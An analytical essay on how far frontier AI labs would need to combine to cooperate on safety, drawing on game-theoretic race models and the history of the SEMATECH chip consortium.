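# Merger or partial sharing: how far AI labs must combine in order to cooperate

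## What AI labs can share, and what a merger adds

The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described to his staff three possible routes to safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). One of these routes would merge the main AI labs or pool their research in an international consortium.

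Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They sell competing products and keep much of their technical work secret, as rivals in most industries do. Unusually, many of the people who run and staff these labs think their product could cause a catastrophe, and that a hurried developer is more likely to cause one. This concern has led to interest in cooperation. How much cooperation would require depends partly on what the labs can offer each other.

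### What a frontier lab owns

The most valuable single item a lab can share is its model weights. A modern AI model is a neural network, in which layers of simple units pass information along connections of varying strength, and the weights are the numbers that record those strengths. An algorithm, not a programmer, sets them during training. It adjusts the connections when the model makes mistakes on examples, and repeats this across a vast collection of text, images and audio.

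The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, divides this work into two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task. In post-training, engineers adapt the base model for use, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising others. Post-training needs less computing and more human labour than pre-training. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and if costs kept growing as they have since 2020, the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

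Whoever holds a model's weights can skip nearly all the work of training it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government might respond to AI threats, quotes a security analysis by Nevo and colleagues, according to which weights embody the computing, data and algorithmic work that went into them, and a thief could in some cases use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. The holder still needs chips and software to run the model, but can also change it. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, relatively few extra training examples can remove a model's safeguards while leaving its capabilities intact.

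To build the next model in the same way, a recipient of weights also needs code and research knowledge. Inference code runs a finished model, and training code produces a new one. Meta has published the weights of its Llama models with inference code but without training code, so outsiders can run and adapt Llama but have to work out for themselves how to train a successor. Research knowledge covers the choices behind the code, including the ideas that failed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls the most valuable of these insights "algorithmic secrets". They can let a developer train a powerful model with fewer resources, and labs increasingly leave them unpublished for commercial reasons.

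A lab that receives a rival's training data can train its own model on it or check what the rival's model has learned from. Such checks matter for safety because filtering the data can stop a model from acquiring some dangerous knowledge.

Sharing computing power is different because chips can't be copied. A lab divides the same hardware between serving customers, research on stronger models and research on safety, so whatever goes to one use is unavailable for the others (Gan 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*). A lab that lends computing power therefore can't use it for its own work until the loan ends.

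Staff carry know-how that nobody wrote down, so a lab that gains another's researchers gains people who know how to use that lab's code and data. These researchers are expensive. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), a study of cooperation under US antitrust law, cites a Bloomberg report that Meta hired one researcher from Apple with a pay package of more than $200 million.

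### From test access to merger

The loosest arrangement is **test access**, which lets one lab's researchers question another lab's model, usually through an API (an interface that passes requests to the model and returns its answers). Felstead expects such testing to catch dangerous behaviour that the developer's own team misses, because each lab has its own blind spots. The owner keeps the weights on its own machines and can end access at any time.

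A lab that lets a rival query its model cannot take back the answers, and the rival could use them for distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation can help a follower catch up, but it does not directly push the frontier forward, since it needs a teacher that already exists. The lab would therefore want a contract that forbids distillation, or a cap on the number of queries.

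Labs can share safety findings, such as reports of incidents and near-misses, methods for testing models, and methods for making them behave as intended. This saves each lab from repeating the others' mistakes. Some of this sharing already happens through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, but the public knows little about how the agreement works in practice.

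A lab cannot withdraw a safety finding once a rival's researchers have understood it, and the finding may help the rival with more than safety. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that joint work can advance a rival's capabilities as a side effect and can require a participant to disclose sensitive technology. The paper is about states, but companies face the same problem. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

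**Code.** Access to training code lets a rival see how the owner builds its models. The owner can end the licence and stop sending updates, but the rival's engineers will still know the ideas they have read and can apply them to future models. Sharing code can therefore narrow the capability gap between the leading developer and the next one for some time after the sharing stops.

**Weights.** A lab that shares its weights gives the recipient a finished model to run and alter on its own machines. How much control the lab keeps depends on who the recipient is. If it publishes the weights for anyone to download, it cannot recall them or make users install a fix. Hosting sites can delete their copies, but people who already have the file keep it. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of such models as a shared international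 problem.

A private transfer to one other lab is less drastic. The recipient can promise to delete the model on request, though the owner must trust that promise or find a way to check it. The transfer also creates a second place from which a thief or a foreign government could steal the weights, so they are only as secure as the weaker lab.

**Joint training of one model.** Two labs can put their chips, data and engineers into a single training run. They then have to agree on how large the model should be, what goes into it, when it is finished and who may use it. They can part afterwards, each with a copy, but they can't recover the money and months of computing they spent, and the model gives neither a lead over the other. Felstead has in mind a more modest kind of joint training, in which labs build models together for testing and comparison.

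A full merger puts the labs under one owner and one management, and combines everything listed above, including the staff. Under any of the looser arrangements, two firms remain, and either can stop cooperating immediately, even if it cannot retrieve what it has already shared. A merger removes that option. The owners could still split the company, but they would have to divide teams that have worked together and decide who keeps a model that both halves know how to build. An independent management with its own view of how fast to go would probably be the hardest thing to restore.

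### Technology, decisions and stakes

These steps range from loose to tight cooperation, but they differ in what the labs combine. Labs can pool any one of three things without pooling the others.

Shared technology means labs have access to the same findings, code, data or weights. Shared decisions means they jointly make choices that each would otherwise make alone, especially how fast to build and when to release. Shared stakes means one lab gains when another succeeds and loses when the other fails, as would happen if each owned a large part of the other's shares.

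Labs can share decisions without sharing technology. One form of cooperation on Felstead's list is a promise by several labs to pause development if a model crosses a safety threshold, which they can make without showing each other any code. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, is a weaker example. As Gan describes it, the signatories commit to internal controls, outside audits and regular meetings on safety standards, but the accord sets no penalties and leaves each company free to develop as fast as it wants. Labs can also share technology by publishing a model's weights, which makes the model available to everyone while each lab continues to make its own decisions.

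Rival labs already share one stake, because a global catastrophe caused by any lab's AI system would harm all of them along with everyone else. They do not share the commercial reward for leading. Gan builds an economic model on this difference.

| Step | Shared technology | Shared decisions | Shared stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test access | Use of a model, no copy | None | None |
| Safety findings | Methods and incident reports | None | None |
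| Code | Software and the ideas in it | None | None |
| Weights | A finished model | At most, terms of use | None |
| Joint training | One model and much of the know-how behind it | For that model | In that model |
| Merger | Everything | Everything | Everything |

The table shows each step in its simplest form and leaves out the common danger. A contract can add terms to any step. A lab might hand over weights in return for a share of the revenue, or make test access conditional on a promise to delay a release until the testers have finished.

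A merger mostly adds what is in the two right-hand columns. Suppose two labs exchange all their code and weights but remain separate companies. Neither has a technical lead on the day of the exchange, but each has its own shareholders, and the lab that first turns the shared technology into a product still takes customers from the other. After a merger, the same shareholders own both teams, so they gain nothing when one team wins a sale from the other, and a single management can decide to wait.

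### How a race can lower safety, and how competition can raise it

A race here means competition that gives each lab a reason to cut safety work to avoid falling behind. Suppose a lab's new model is ready except for three more months of testing. If the lab waits, a less cautious rival may release first and win the customers. If it skips the tests, it keeps its place, and much of any resulting harm falls on people who never bought the product. The rival's managers face the same choice and can guess what the first lab will do. Both labs might prefer that they both test for three months, yet neither does. Labs face the same pressure when they allocate chips, because computing power used for safety research can't be used to build a stronger model.

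Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported on a petition from the summer of 2026 in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to back an international framework for slowing development. The signatories wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". The petition is good evidence of how employees see the incentive, but it does not measure how much safety work the labs have dropped.

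Competition can also improve safety. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on whether to centralise the development of human-level AI, gives several reasons. Rivals have a motive to examine each other's systems and publicise the faults. A lab may publish safety research to look more responsible than its competitors. And if customers want safer products, the lab that makes them wins business. On this view, a merger harms safety in some ways as well as helping it in others, because it leaves fewer outsiders with both the skill to spot malpractice and a reason to expose it.

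The strength of these effects depends a good deal on what customers can see. Forethought itself says that buyers must want safety and be able to recognise it. A company that uses an AI model to write software will notice if the model deletes its files, and may switch supplier. It has much less reason to notice, or care, whether the same model would help a stranger plan an attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also stresses that tests before release are an unreliable guide to how a model behaves in use, which makes it harder for even a careful buyer to compare two labs. So competition seems more likely to reward reliability than to prevent harm to third parties. Rivals could catch some of the faults that customers miss or ignore, provided that they get enough access to find them.

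Forethought leaves open which effect is larger, but gives two reasons a merger might not end the race. Teams inside one organisation can compete with each other, and a merger removes rivalry only between the labs that join it. A single Western project would still have to worry about Chinese developers, and its creation might prompt China to speed up.

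## How sharing technology changes a race

Whether sharing makes a race safer depends on how close the labs are in the race and how much each would lose if a rival won. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models both quantities mathematically. The model is very simple, but it isolates the trade-off well, and researchers have since extended or challenged it in several newer models.

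### One winner, decided by capability and risk

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team draws a capability, c, at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ. Capability covers the team's skill and resources, and it stays fixed during the race. Each team chooses its safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its system first.

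The winner's system works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Armstrong and colleagues call the difference, e, "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A team that drops every precaution gains 1 point. If µ is 10, two teams usually differ in skill by more than that, so cutting corners rarely changes who wins. If µ is 0.1, cutting corners can always change the winner.

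Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. They solve for it under three conditions: no team knows any capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows every capability. Putting µ = 1 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Cost of losing (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
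|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Making it less bad for a team to lose reduces risk in every case. Adding teams increases risk, except at higher values of µ when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak team is to win.

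Armstrong and colleagues were surprised by how information affects safety in their model. The race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a team then can't tell when a little less safety would win. If teams already know their own capability, learning each other's can make the race safer or more dangerous. With e = 0.5 and µ = 1, making every team's capability public is safer than keeping it private, but with e = 1 and a larger µ it is more dangerous. This matters for test access because such access shows a lab how good its rival's model is.

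### Two labs and a known gap

The case closest to code or weight sharing has two labs that know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by some gap and chooses a safety level s. To overtake, the follower needs a higher score, so it has to set its own safety just below s − gap. Its system then works with roughly that probability, which is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower gets (1 − e) × s. Overtaking therefore pays if

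s − gap > (1 − e) × s

which simplifies to s > gap / e. A leader that wants to stay in front can't be safer than gap / e (or 1, if the ratio is larger than 1). It has no reason to be less safe either, since that would only add to its own risk. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule for the case in which all capabilities are public.

In an invented example, the gap is 0.3 and the cost of losing is 0.6. The leader's safety is then 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, so half of such races end in disaster. If the leader shares its code and the gap halves to 0.15, the follower becomes a more serious threat and the leader's safety drops to 0.25. If there is also a promise that the loser will receive the winner's weights, and this cuts the cost of losing to 0.2, safety rises to 0.75. If the labs merge, nobody is left to overtake them. The paper's formulas start at two teams, but under its payoffs a single team's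 expected payoff is its safety level, s, so it chooses s = 1.

| Arrangement (illustration) | Gap | Cost of losing | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing shared | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Code shared | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Code shared, winner's weights promised to the loser | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Weights promised, no code shared | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Merger | None | None | 1 |

Sharing raises safety in this model only if it cuts the penalty for losing by a larger proportion than the gap. In the example, the code halves the gap, so the promise has to bring the penalty below 0.3 before the leader is safer than with no deal. The promise alone does as well as a merger. The code adds nothing to safety here, although it might be needed to get the follower to sign.

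Sharing weights can have both effects, and the terms determine which is larger. Receiving weights during a race makes a follower more capable immediately, which narrows the gap, while knowing it will receive them after losing makes defeat less painful. The licence matters as much as the date. A follower that is allowed to study the leader's model but not sell anything built on it becomes a stronger competitor with nearly as much to lose as before. If it can sell products but not train its own models on the weights, sharing probably does more to soften defeat than to narrow the gap.

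The promise also has to be believable, because nothing in the model gives a lab a reason to hand over its weights once it has won. Companies can write a contract and go to court to enforce it. This is harder for states, and it is also harder for companies if the winner has become far more powerful than whoever would enforce the contract.

Some of the danger arises because the labs can't bind themselves. In the row where they share only code, if the leader could commit irrevocably to full safety, the follower would overtake it with a safety level just under 0.85. The leader would lose the race but collect about 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.34, more than the 0.25 it gets by staying in front. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which models firms that divide resources between speed and safety, also finds that commitment devices can help in some circumstances.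 According to the University of Chicago's summary, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one firm convincingly commits to caution, its competitors should slow down as well.

### When labs share every finding at once

Under the rule s = gap / e, if two labs share all their technology but remain rivals, the gap is zero and so is the leader's safety, however mild the consequences of losing. Gan reaches the opposite conclusion, that labs stop racing if they immediately share every capability finding.

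In Gan's model, three labs each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable, while safety research is fixed at 5 percent. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. Gan sets the numbers so that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The 75 percent figure comes from a worked example by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, so the model's percentages are useful for comparing arrangements but not as forecasts.

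When every finding reaches every lab at once, no lab can get ahead. Extra research by one lab makes all of them arrive sooner and raises everyone's risk in the same proportion. Each lab then faces the same trade-off as a joint owner of all three would, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 6 percent.

The two models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about what happens after the sharing. In the first, a lab that has received its rival's code can still win by itself if it drops some precautions, and it keeps the prize. In Gan's, the lab's later discoveries also go to its rivals, so it gains nothing by hurrying. A one-off transfer of code or weights is much closer to the first case. Gan lists three ways real publication falls short of the ideal: delaying publication gives a lab a head start until it publishes, keeping some research private restores a reason to hurry,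 and published findings also reach foreign rivals. Neither paper establishes how much sharing is enough to turn a harmful exchange into a helpful one.

Gan's figures do support the point about stakes. In the baseline, half of the labs' combined value at the end of the race goes to whoever wins the prize. If only a quarter does and nothing else changes, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent, even though the labs share no technology.

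### Technology in return for restraint

In the cases discussed so far, the leader gives its technology away without asking the follower to do anything. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a trade in which the leader shares technology and the follower stops competing for the most dangerous technology in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which shares civilian nuclear knowledge with countries and checks that they aren't building weapons.

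In the model, two states are racing to develop AI, and one is ahead. In every period, each state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause a failure that harms both states. Discoveries are useful in themselves, especially when only one state has them. At some unknown point, one more discovery produces "transformative AI", which brings a lasting benefit to the state that reaches it first and a lasting cost to the other. At the end of each period, the leader can share some of its knowledge with the follower.

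If the states race, both do research until one wins or falls so far behind that it gives up. Under the bargain, the follower does no research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays constant. If either side breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently. The follower gets a growing stock of technology without having to develop it, and the leader is sure to finish first. Failures are also rarer, because only the leader experiments and it shares only what it has already tried.

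The leader and the follower must both agree to the bargain, and whether they do depends on the gap between them. A follower close behind would rather try to win, while a leader far ahead has little to fear from a race and would rather keep its discoveries. In one numerical example from Stafford and Trager, the deal holds only when the follower is exactly two discoveries behind. The follower refuses if the gap is one discovery, and the leader refuses if it is three or more. They call this the Goldilocks effect.

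It occurs when ordinary AI advances are moderately valuable and the stakes of finishing first are high. If ordinary advances are worth little, a large enough gap prevents the race because the follower either drops out or accepts a deal. If they are worth a great deal, no gap prevents it, because both sides gain too much from doing their own research.

High stakes help this bargain succeed, contrary to what the earlier models suggest. When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm from losing in their example from 4 to 1 (in units where a period of research costs 1), the bargain fails at every gap. The follower would accept it even from close behind, but the leader no longer fears a race enough to share. A promise that makes losing less harmful could therefore remove a leader's reason for offering technology. This suggests that it may be unwise for labs to agree on what the loser will receive before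 the follower has agreed to stop.

The deal can sometimes hold even when one side could cheat in secret. In one extension, the follower can do research secretly but is still sometimes better off keeping its word, for example when transformative AI is probably far away or when an accident would be likely or severe. In another, the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares technology on a fixed schedule. This works for some parameter values, but the deal can collapse through bad luck if the leader discovers nothing new and runs out of things to share, because the follower can't distinguish that from a broken promise.

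The leader can sometimes pay the follower to stop racing, but under a payment deal the gap between them keeps growing. Once the gap is large enough, the follower can no longer threaten to race, so the leader can stop paying. The follower expects this and refuses the deal at the start. Sharing technology keeps the gap fixed, so the follower can still threaten to race. The problem with payments is worst when discoveries come quickly but the end of the race is far off. It should be milder between companies in one country, because courts can enforce payments there.

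Stafford and Trager use the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United Nations General Assembly approved in 1968, as a real example. The United States and the Soviet Union had drafted a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without such weapons objected to a permanent division between themselves and the countries that had them, and several were close enough to building a bomb that their objection mattered. The final text obliges members to facilitate exchanges of civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have them.

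It is debatable how much of this the bargain explains. Security guarantees from allies also mattered, and the scholar Dane Swango denies that the treaty was such a trade. Some studies found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, though one of these also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. This problem would probably be worse for AI labs, because the code behind last year's model would help a lab build next year's, whereas reactor technology is at least partly distinct from bomb technology.

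For a lab, "restraint" would mean no longer training frontier models and relying on a rival's older ones. That is a drastic, shared decision, so the theoretical model is a poor guide to exchanges in which both labs keep building.

### Uncertain winners and hidden progress

The gap / e rule assumes that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, instead give each side a probability of winning that depends on how "decisive" the race is, meaning how reliably a small lead brings victory. With their formula, and equal safety on both sides, a follower 0.3 behind wins 43 percent of the time if decisiveness is 1 and 5 percent of the time if it is 10. Halving the gap raises those chances to 46 and 18 percent. Sharing code therefore changes the follower's chances much more in a race where the better team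 nearly always wins than in one decided mostly by luck.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar model, with a "winner's advantage" in place of the penalty for losing. Racing against a cautious rival multiplies a player's odds of winning by a factor that shrinks as technological uncertainty grows, so cutting corners helps less when nobody knows which approach will work.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also weaken the information result. They find that knowing each other's capability is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In other races the benefit outweighs the danger, because players who discover that they are far apart compete less. They also cite an earlier model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap raises risk when the harm from losing is high and lowers it only when that harm is low. This challenges the idea that a larger lead always reduces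 risk, since a desperate follower may take bigger risks the further behind it is.

Some behavioural evidence points the same way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a simplified race chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. Their general appetite for risk did not significantly predict these choices after accounting for race position and earlier play. A code transfer might therefore make a follower less inclined to develop unsafely, even as it puts pressure on the leader. However, people playing a game are only a rough stand-in for a company's board.

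In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team also chooses its safety level only once, so no team can reward or punish another later. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances steadily in the background. Only racing is stable if the danger from running ahead of safety is low, only restraint is stable if it is high, and either can happen in between. Under restraint, a leader races to a chosen distance beyond the safety threshold and then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Closing the gap between firms doesn't have to make them race, because under restraint level firms pause together unless they are already too far past the threshold.

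Hidden progress makes this harder to sustain, because a firm that can conceal what it has built until release can build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour openness about internal capabilities, whereas the 2013 model implied that ignorance was better. The newer argument seems more relevant to labs that release one model after another and can react to each other. It also implies that access to a rival's unreleased models is more valuable than access to those already on sale.

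Even a safety finding can reveal progress. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) considers a lab that has verified a dangerous capability in its own model. A public warning helps others prepare, but it also suggests to a competitor that the lab is ahead. If dangerous findings are a strong enough sign of progress, some warnings lead the competitor to speed up, and advanced labs respond by withholding warnings more often. Ding's example is Anthropic's disclosure in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. Public records don't show whether the disclosure changed OpenAI's plans.

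Ding finds that voluntary warnings reduce accidents overall, even though a competitor may speed up after one, when a lab's only reward for warning is a lower chance of a shared accident. The lab stays silent if the competitor's reaction would harm it more than the warning would help. Paying labs to report can undo this result, because a lab may then warn even when the reaction does more harm. Adding a confidential channel alongside public warnings can make the competitor less likely to speed up after each public warning.

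### Danger from the loser, and what a merged lab would choose

In the 2013 model, only the winner can cause a disaster, and the disaster ruins everyone equally. But real labs that finish second still run powerful systems. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, models a follower that starts six months late and has its own risk of catastrophe. That risk begins when the follower reaches the dangerous stage of development and falls as it accumulates safety knowledge. Under this model, there is good reason to share safety research even with a lab that has no hope of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's choices affect safety, because safety is then partly a public good and each side leaves some of the work to the other.

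Disasters also vary in severity. In Stafford and Trager's model, failures can happen repeatedly and harm both sides without ending the game, which gives the players a reason to cooperate early. A lab that sees a rival suffer a damaging but limited accident may become more careful, which cannot happen in a model with a single all-or-nothing disaster.

The least realistic number in the worked example is the merged lab's perfect safety. The newer models agree that merging some labs reduces risk even when other rivals stay outside. In Gan's baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 81 percent with four labs, 75 percent with three and 53 percent with two. Those figures hold each lab's computing power constant, whereas a merged lab would have both labs' chips. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues come closer to a real merger by dividing a fixed pool of resources among firms, and they also find that having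 more firms increases speed and risk. With enough firms, all of them race even though each expects advanced AI to do it more harm than good. According to the University of Chicago summary, a firm that drops out would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

A merged lab with no rivals might still hurry. The 2013 model assumes that delay does no harm, so a lone team loses nothing by taking every precaution. In Gan's model, labs value earlier profits, and even when they act as one they accept a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. That calculation includes only the owners' losses, not those of customers and everyone else who would suffer. Treating a merged lab as choosing a single safety level also assumes that its members agree, which may not be true if teams inside it compete.

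## Joint research by rival firms: the chip consortium SEMATECH

Companies in other industries have pooled research without merging. In 1987 a group of American chipmakers founded SEMATECH, short for Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology, to do research for all of them while they continued to sell competing chips. They shared some technology and some research decisions, but each kept its own profits.

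### A consortium against Japan

Japan replaced the United States as the world's leading chip producer in 1985, according to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), a review by Congress's auditors of the consortium's first five years. Gordon Moore of Intel said in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* that Japanese plants got 98 percent of their wafers (the silicon discs that carry the chips) through the production line, compared with 80 to 90 percent at American plants. He said the Japanese plants also turned out two to three times as many wafers in a given time with the same equipment.

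The US government worried that its weapons would come to depend on foreign chips. Congress let the Defense Department match the members' payments with up to $100 million a year, which gave SEMATECH an annual budget of about $200 million. Public funding eventually totaled about $850 million.

*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) describes SEMATECH's rules. The 14 members, among them Intel, IBM, AT&T, Motorola and Texas Instruments, each paid 1 percent of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members had been spending about 10 percent of sales on research, so the dues were roughly a tenth of a typical research budget. About 220 of the 400 technical staff in Austin, Texas, were on loan from member companies. SEMATECH could not sell chips and did not design them, and members could still do any research they liked on their own. A 1984 statute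 had already loosened antitrust restrictions on joint research.

SEMATECH first planned two production lines, one using IBM's technology for one type of memory chip and the other using AT&T's for another. Moore recalled that this worked badly, partly because some members expected to receive next-generation technology while others expected joint research on manufacturing.

Members shared what GAO calls "precompetitive" information about their processes and equipment, and they developed common methods for testing machines. They often discovered that they had been guarding similar trade secrets and struggling with the same problems. But they were reluctant to share the process technology that determined their success in the market. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) gives this reluctance as the main reason SEMATECH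 shifted in its second year from joint work among chipmakers to work with their equipment suppliers.

GAO gives another reason for the change. An internal study in 1989 found that members planned to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, which threatened the suppliers' survival. The two explanations are broadly compatible, since all the members needed good machines and none sold them. SEMATECH had originally planned to spend more than 80 percent of its budget internally, but by 1991 about 48 percent went to outside research, mostly through contracts with suppliers.

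Secrecy then became a problem among the suppliers, who also competed with one another and feared leaks. Ham and colleagues report that most equipment projects came to take place at the suppliers' own sites, and that suppliers generally kept the intellectual property. Three members, LSI Logic, Micron and Harris, left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had strayed from developing advanced chip processes into giving cash grants to equipment companies.

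SEMATECH at first barred suppliers from selling jointly developed equipment to non-members for a year. The rule gave companies a reason to pay dues of at least $1 million a year, since otherwise they could have bought the same machines at the same time without joining. It also angered the companies left out, and SEMATECH dropped it in late 1991, although members could still get new equipment six to nine months early. T.J. Rodgers, who ran the smaller chipmaker Cypress, called the consortium an "exclusive country club" (MIT Technology Review, 2011).

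American chipmakers regained the lead by the early 1990s. It is hard to say how much SEMATECH contributed, because a trade agreement had reduced Japanese competition, Japan had gone into recession, and American companies had moved to more profitable kinds of chips. Economists have tried to answer the narrower question of how much SEMATECH affected its members' own research.

### What happened to members' research spending

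Irwin and Klenow set out two reasons for a consortium like this. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, companies agree to pay for research that each would otherwise leave to the others because the results spread to rivals. Members' total research spending should then rise, by at most the $100 million a year they paid in. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, the consortium does research once that each member would otherwise have done separately, so total spending should fall.

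Irwin and Klenow compared members with non-members, using accounts from 71 American semiconductor companies between 1970 and 1993. Members' research spending rose from 10.5 to 11.4 percent of sales after SEMATECH opened, while non-members' rose from 7.4 to 11.3 percent. After allowing for each company's usual level of spending, its age, its spending the year before and industry-wide changes, they estimated that membership lowered research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales. At 1.4 percent, the reduction in 1991 would be about $300 million, or 9 percent of research spending by all the companies in the sample. They interpret this as members getting the same knowledge for less money.

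They acknowledge that their method has limits. It shows only how members changed relative to non-members, and companies chose whether to join. The data also cover only six of the 14 members.

In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang reran the analysis with some of the original data and found serious errors. The published results for research as a share of sales and as a share of assets had been swapped. One estimate printed as a fall of 1.04 percentage points should have been 0.01, although the version that gave larger companies more weight still showed a fall of about 1.5 points. Twelve of the 71 companies did not make or design chips. Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five years of data, but the estimates remained unstable, with large margins of error. They conclude, with reservations, that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat. The $300 million figure is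 therefore better evidence that spending fell than of how much it fell.

They also dispute what a fall in research spending would mean. Suppose two companies must each complete the same three preliminary projects before starting a product of their own, and neither can afford to. If they split the preliminary work, both may go ahead, so sharing can raise research spending. Commitment can also lower it, for a reason explained in the theory below.

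The best evidence that members valued SEMATECH is that they kept paying for it. Flamm and Wang report that members contributed more after federal funding ended in 1996 than they had before. This shows that SEMATECH was worth the money to the companies, but not that it was worth $850 million to the public.

### Sharing results, deciding together, or merging

The standard theory of joint research comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988). In it, two firms sell the same product at a price of a − bQ, where Q is their total output, so the price falls as they produce more. Each unit costs A to make before any research. A firm that does an amount of research x lowers its own unit cost by x and its rival's by βx. The spillover, β, runs from 0, when the rival learns nothing, to 1, when it learns everything. Research costs γx²/2, so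 each further cut in unit cost is more expensive than the last.

The firms choose their research first and their output afterwards. Solving the second step gives firm 1's output for any choice of research:

[(a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3b

The sign of the last term depends on β. If β is below one half, firm 2's research reduces firm 1's sales, because it mainly lowers firm 2's own costs. Above one half, firm 1 learns enough from that research for its sales to rise.

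D'Aspremont and Jacquemin then calculate how much research the firms would do under three arrangements. The firms can decide everything separately, set their research levels to maximise their combined profit but still compete on sales, or act as one firm in both, as if they had merged.

| Arrangement | Research by each firm (x) |
|---|---|
| Separate research | (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)] |
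| Joint research decisions, separate sales | (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²] |
| Merger | (a − A)(1 + β) / [4bγ − (1 + β)²] |

This example uses a − A = 100, b = 1 and γ = 4. With no sharing, β is 0 and each firm's research is 100 × 2 / (18 − 2) = 12.5. With full sharing, β is 1 and each firm's unit cost falls by twice its own research, because it also gets the other firm's results. A merged firm would share everything internally, so β is also 1 in the last row.

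| Arrangement (illustration) | Each firm's own research | Fall in unit cost | Total output | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing, separate decisions | 12.5 | 12.5 | 75 | 2,188 |
| Full sharing, separate decisions | 6.25 | 12.5 | 75 | 2,656 |
| Full sharing, joint research decisions | 14.3 | 28.6 | 85.7 | 2,857 |
| Merger | 16.7 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 3,333 |

When the firms share all their results but still decide separately how much research to do, each halves its research. Each firm pays the full cost of its own research while its rival benefits just as much, so each would rather free ride on the other's work. In this example free riding does not harm customers, because each firm also receives its rival's results and so ends up with as many results as before.

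They cancel only because the model assumes that the firms' discoveries always add up. If the discoveries instead overlap, so that both firms' money buys a single set of results at the original cost, sharing without joint decisions shrinks the reduction in unit cost from 12.5 to 5.9 and lowers output from 75 to 70.6. *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (Kamien, Muller and Zang, 1992) likewise finds that sharing results while deciding separately slows technical progress and raises prices, compared with independent research.

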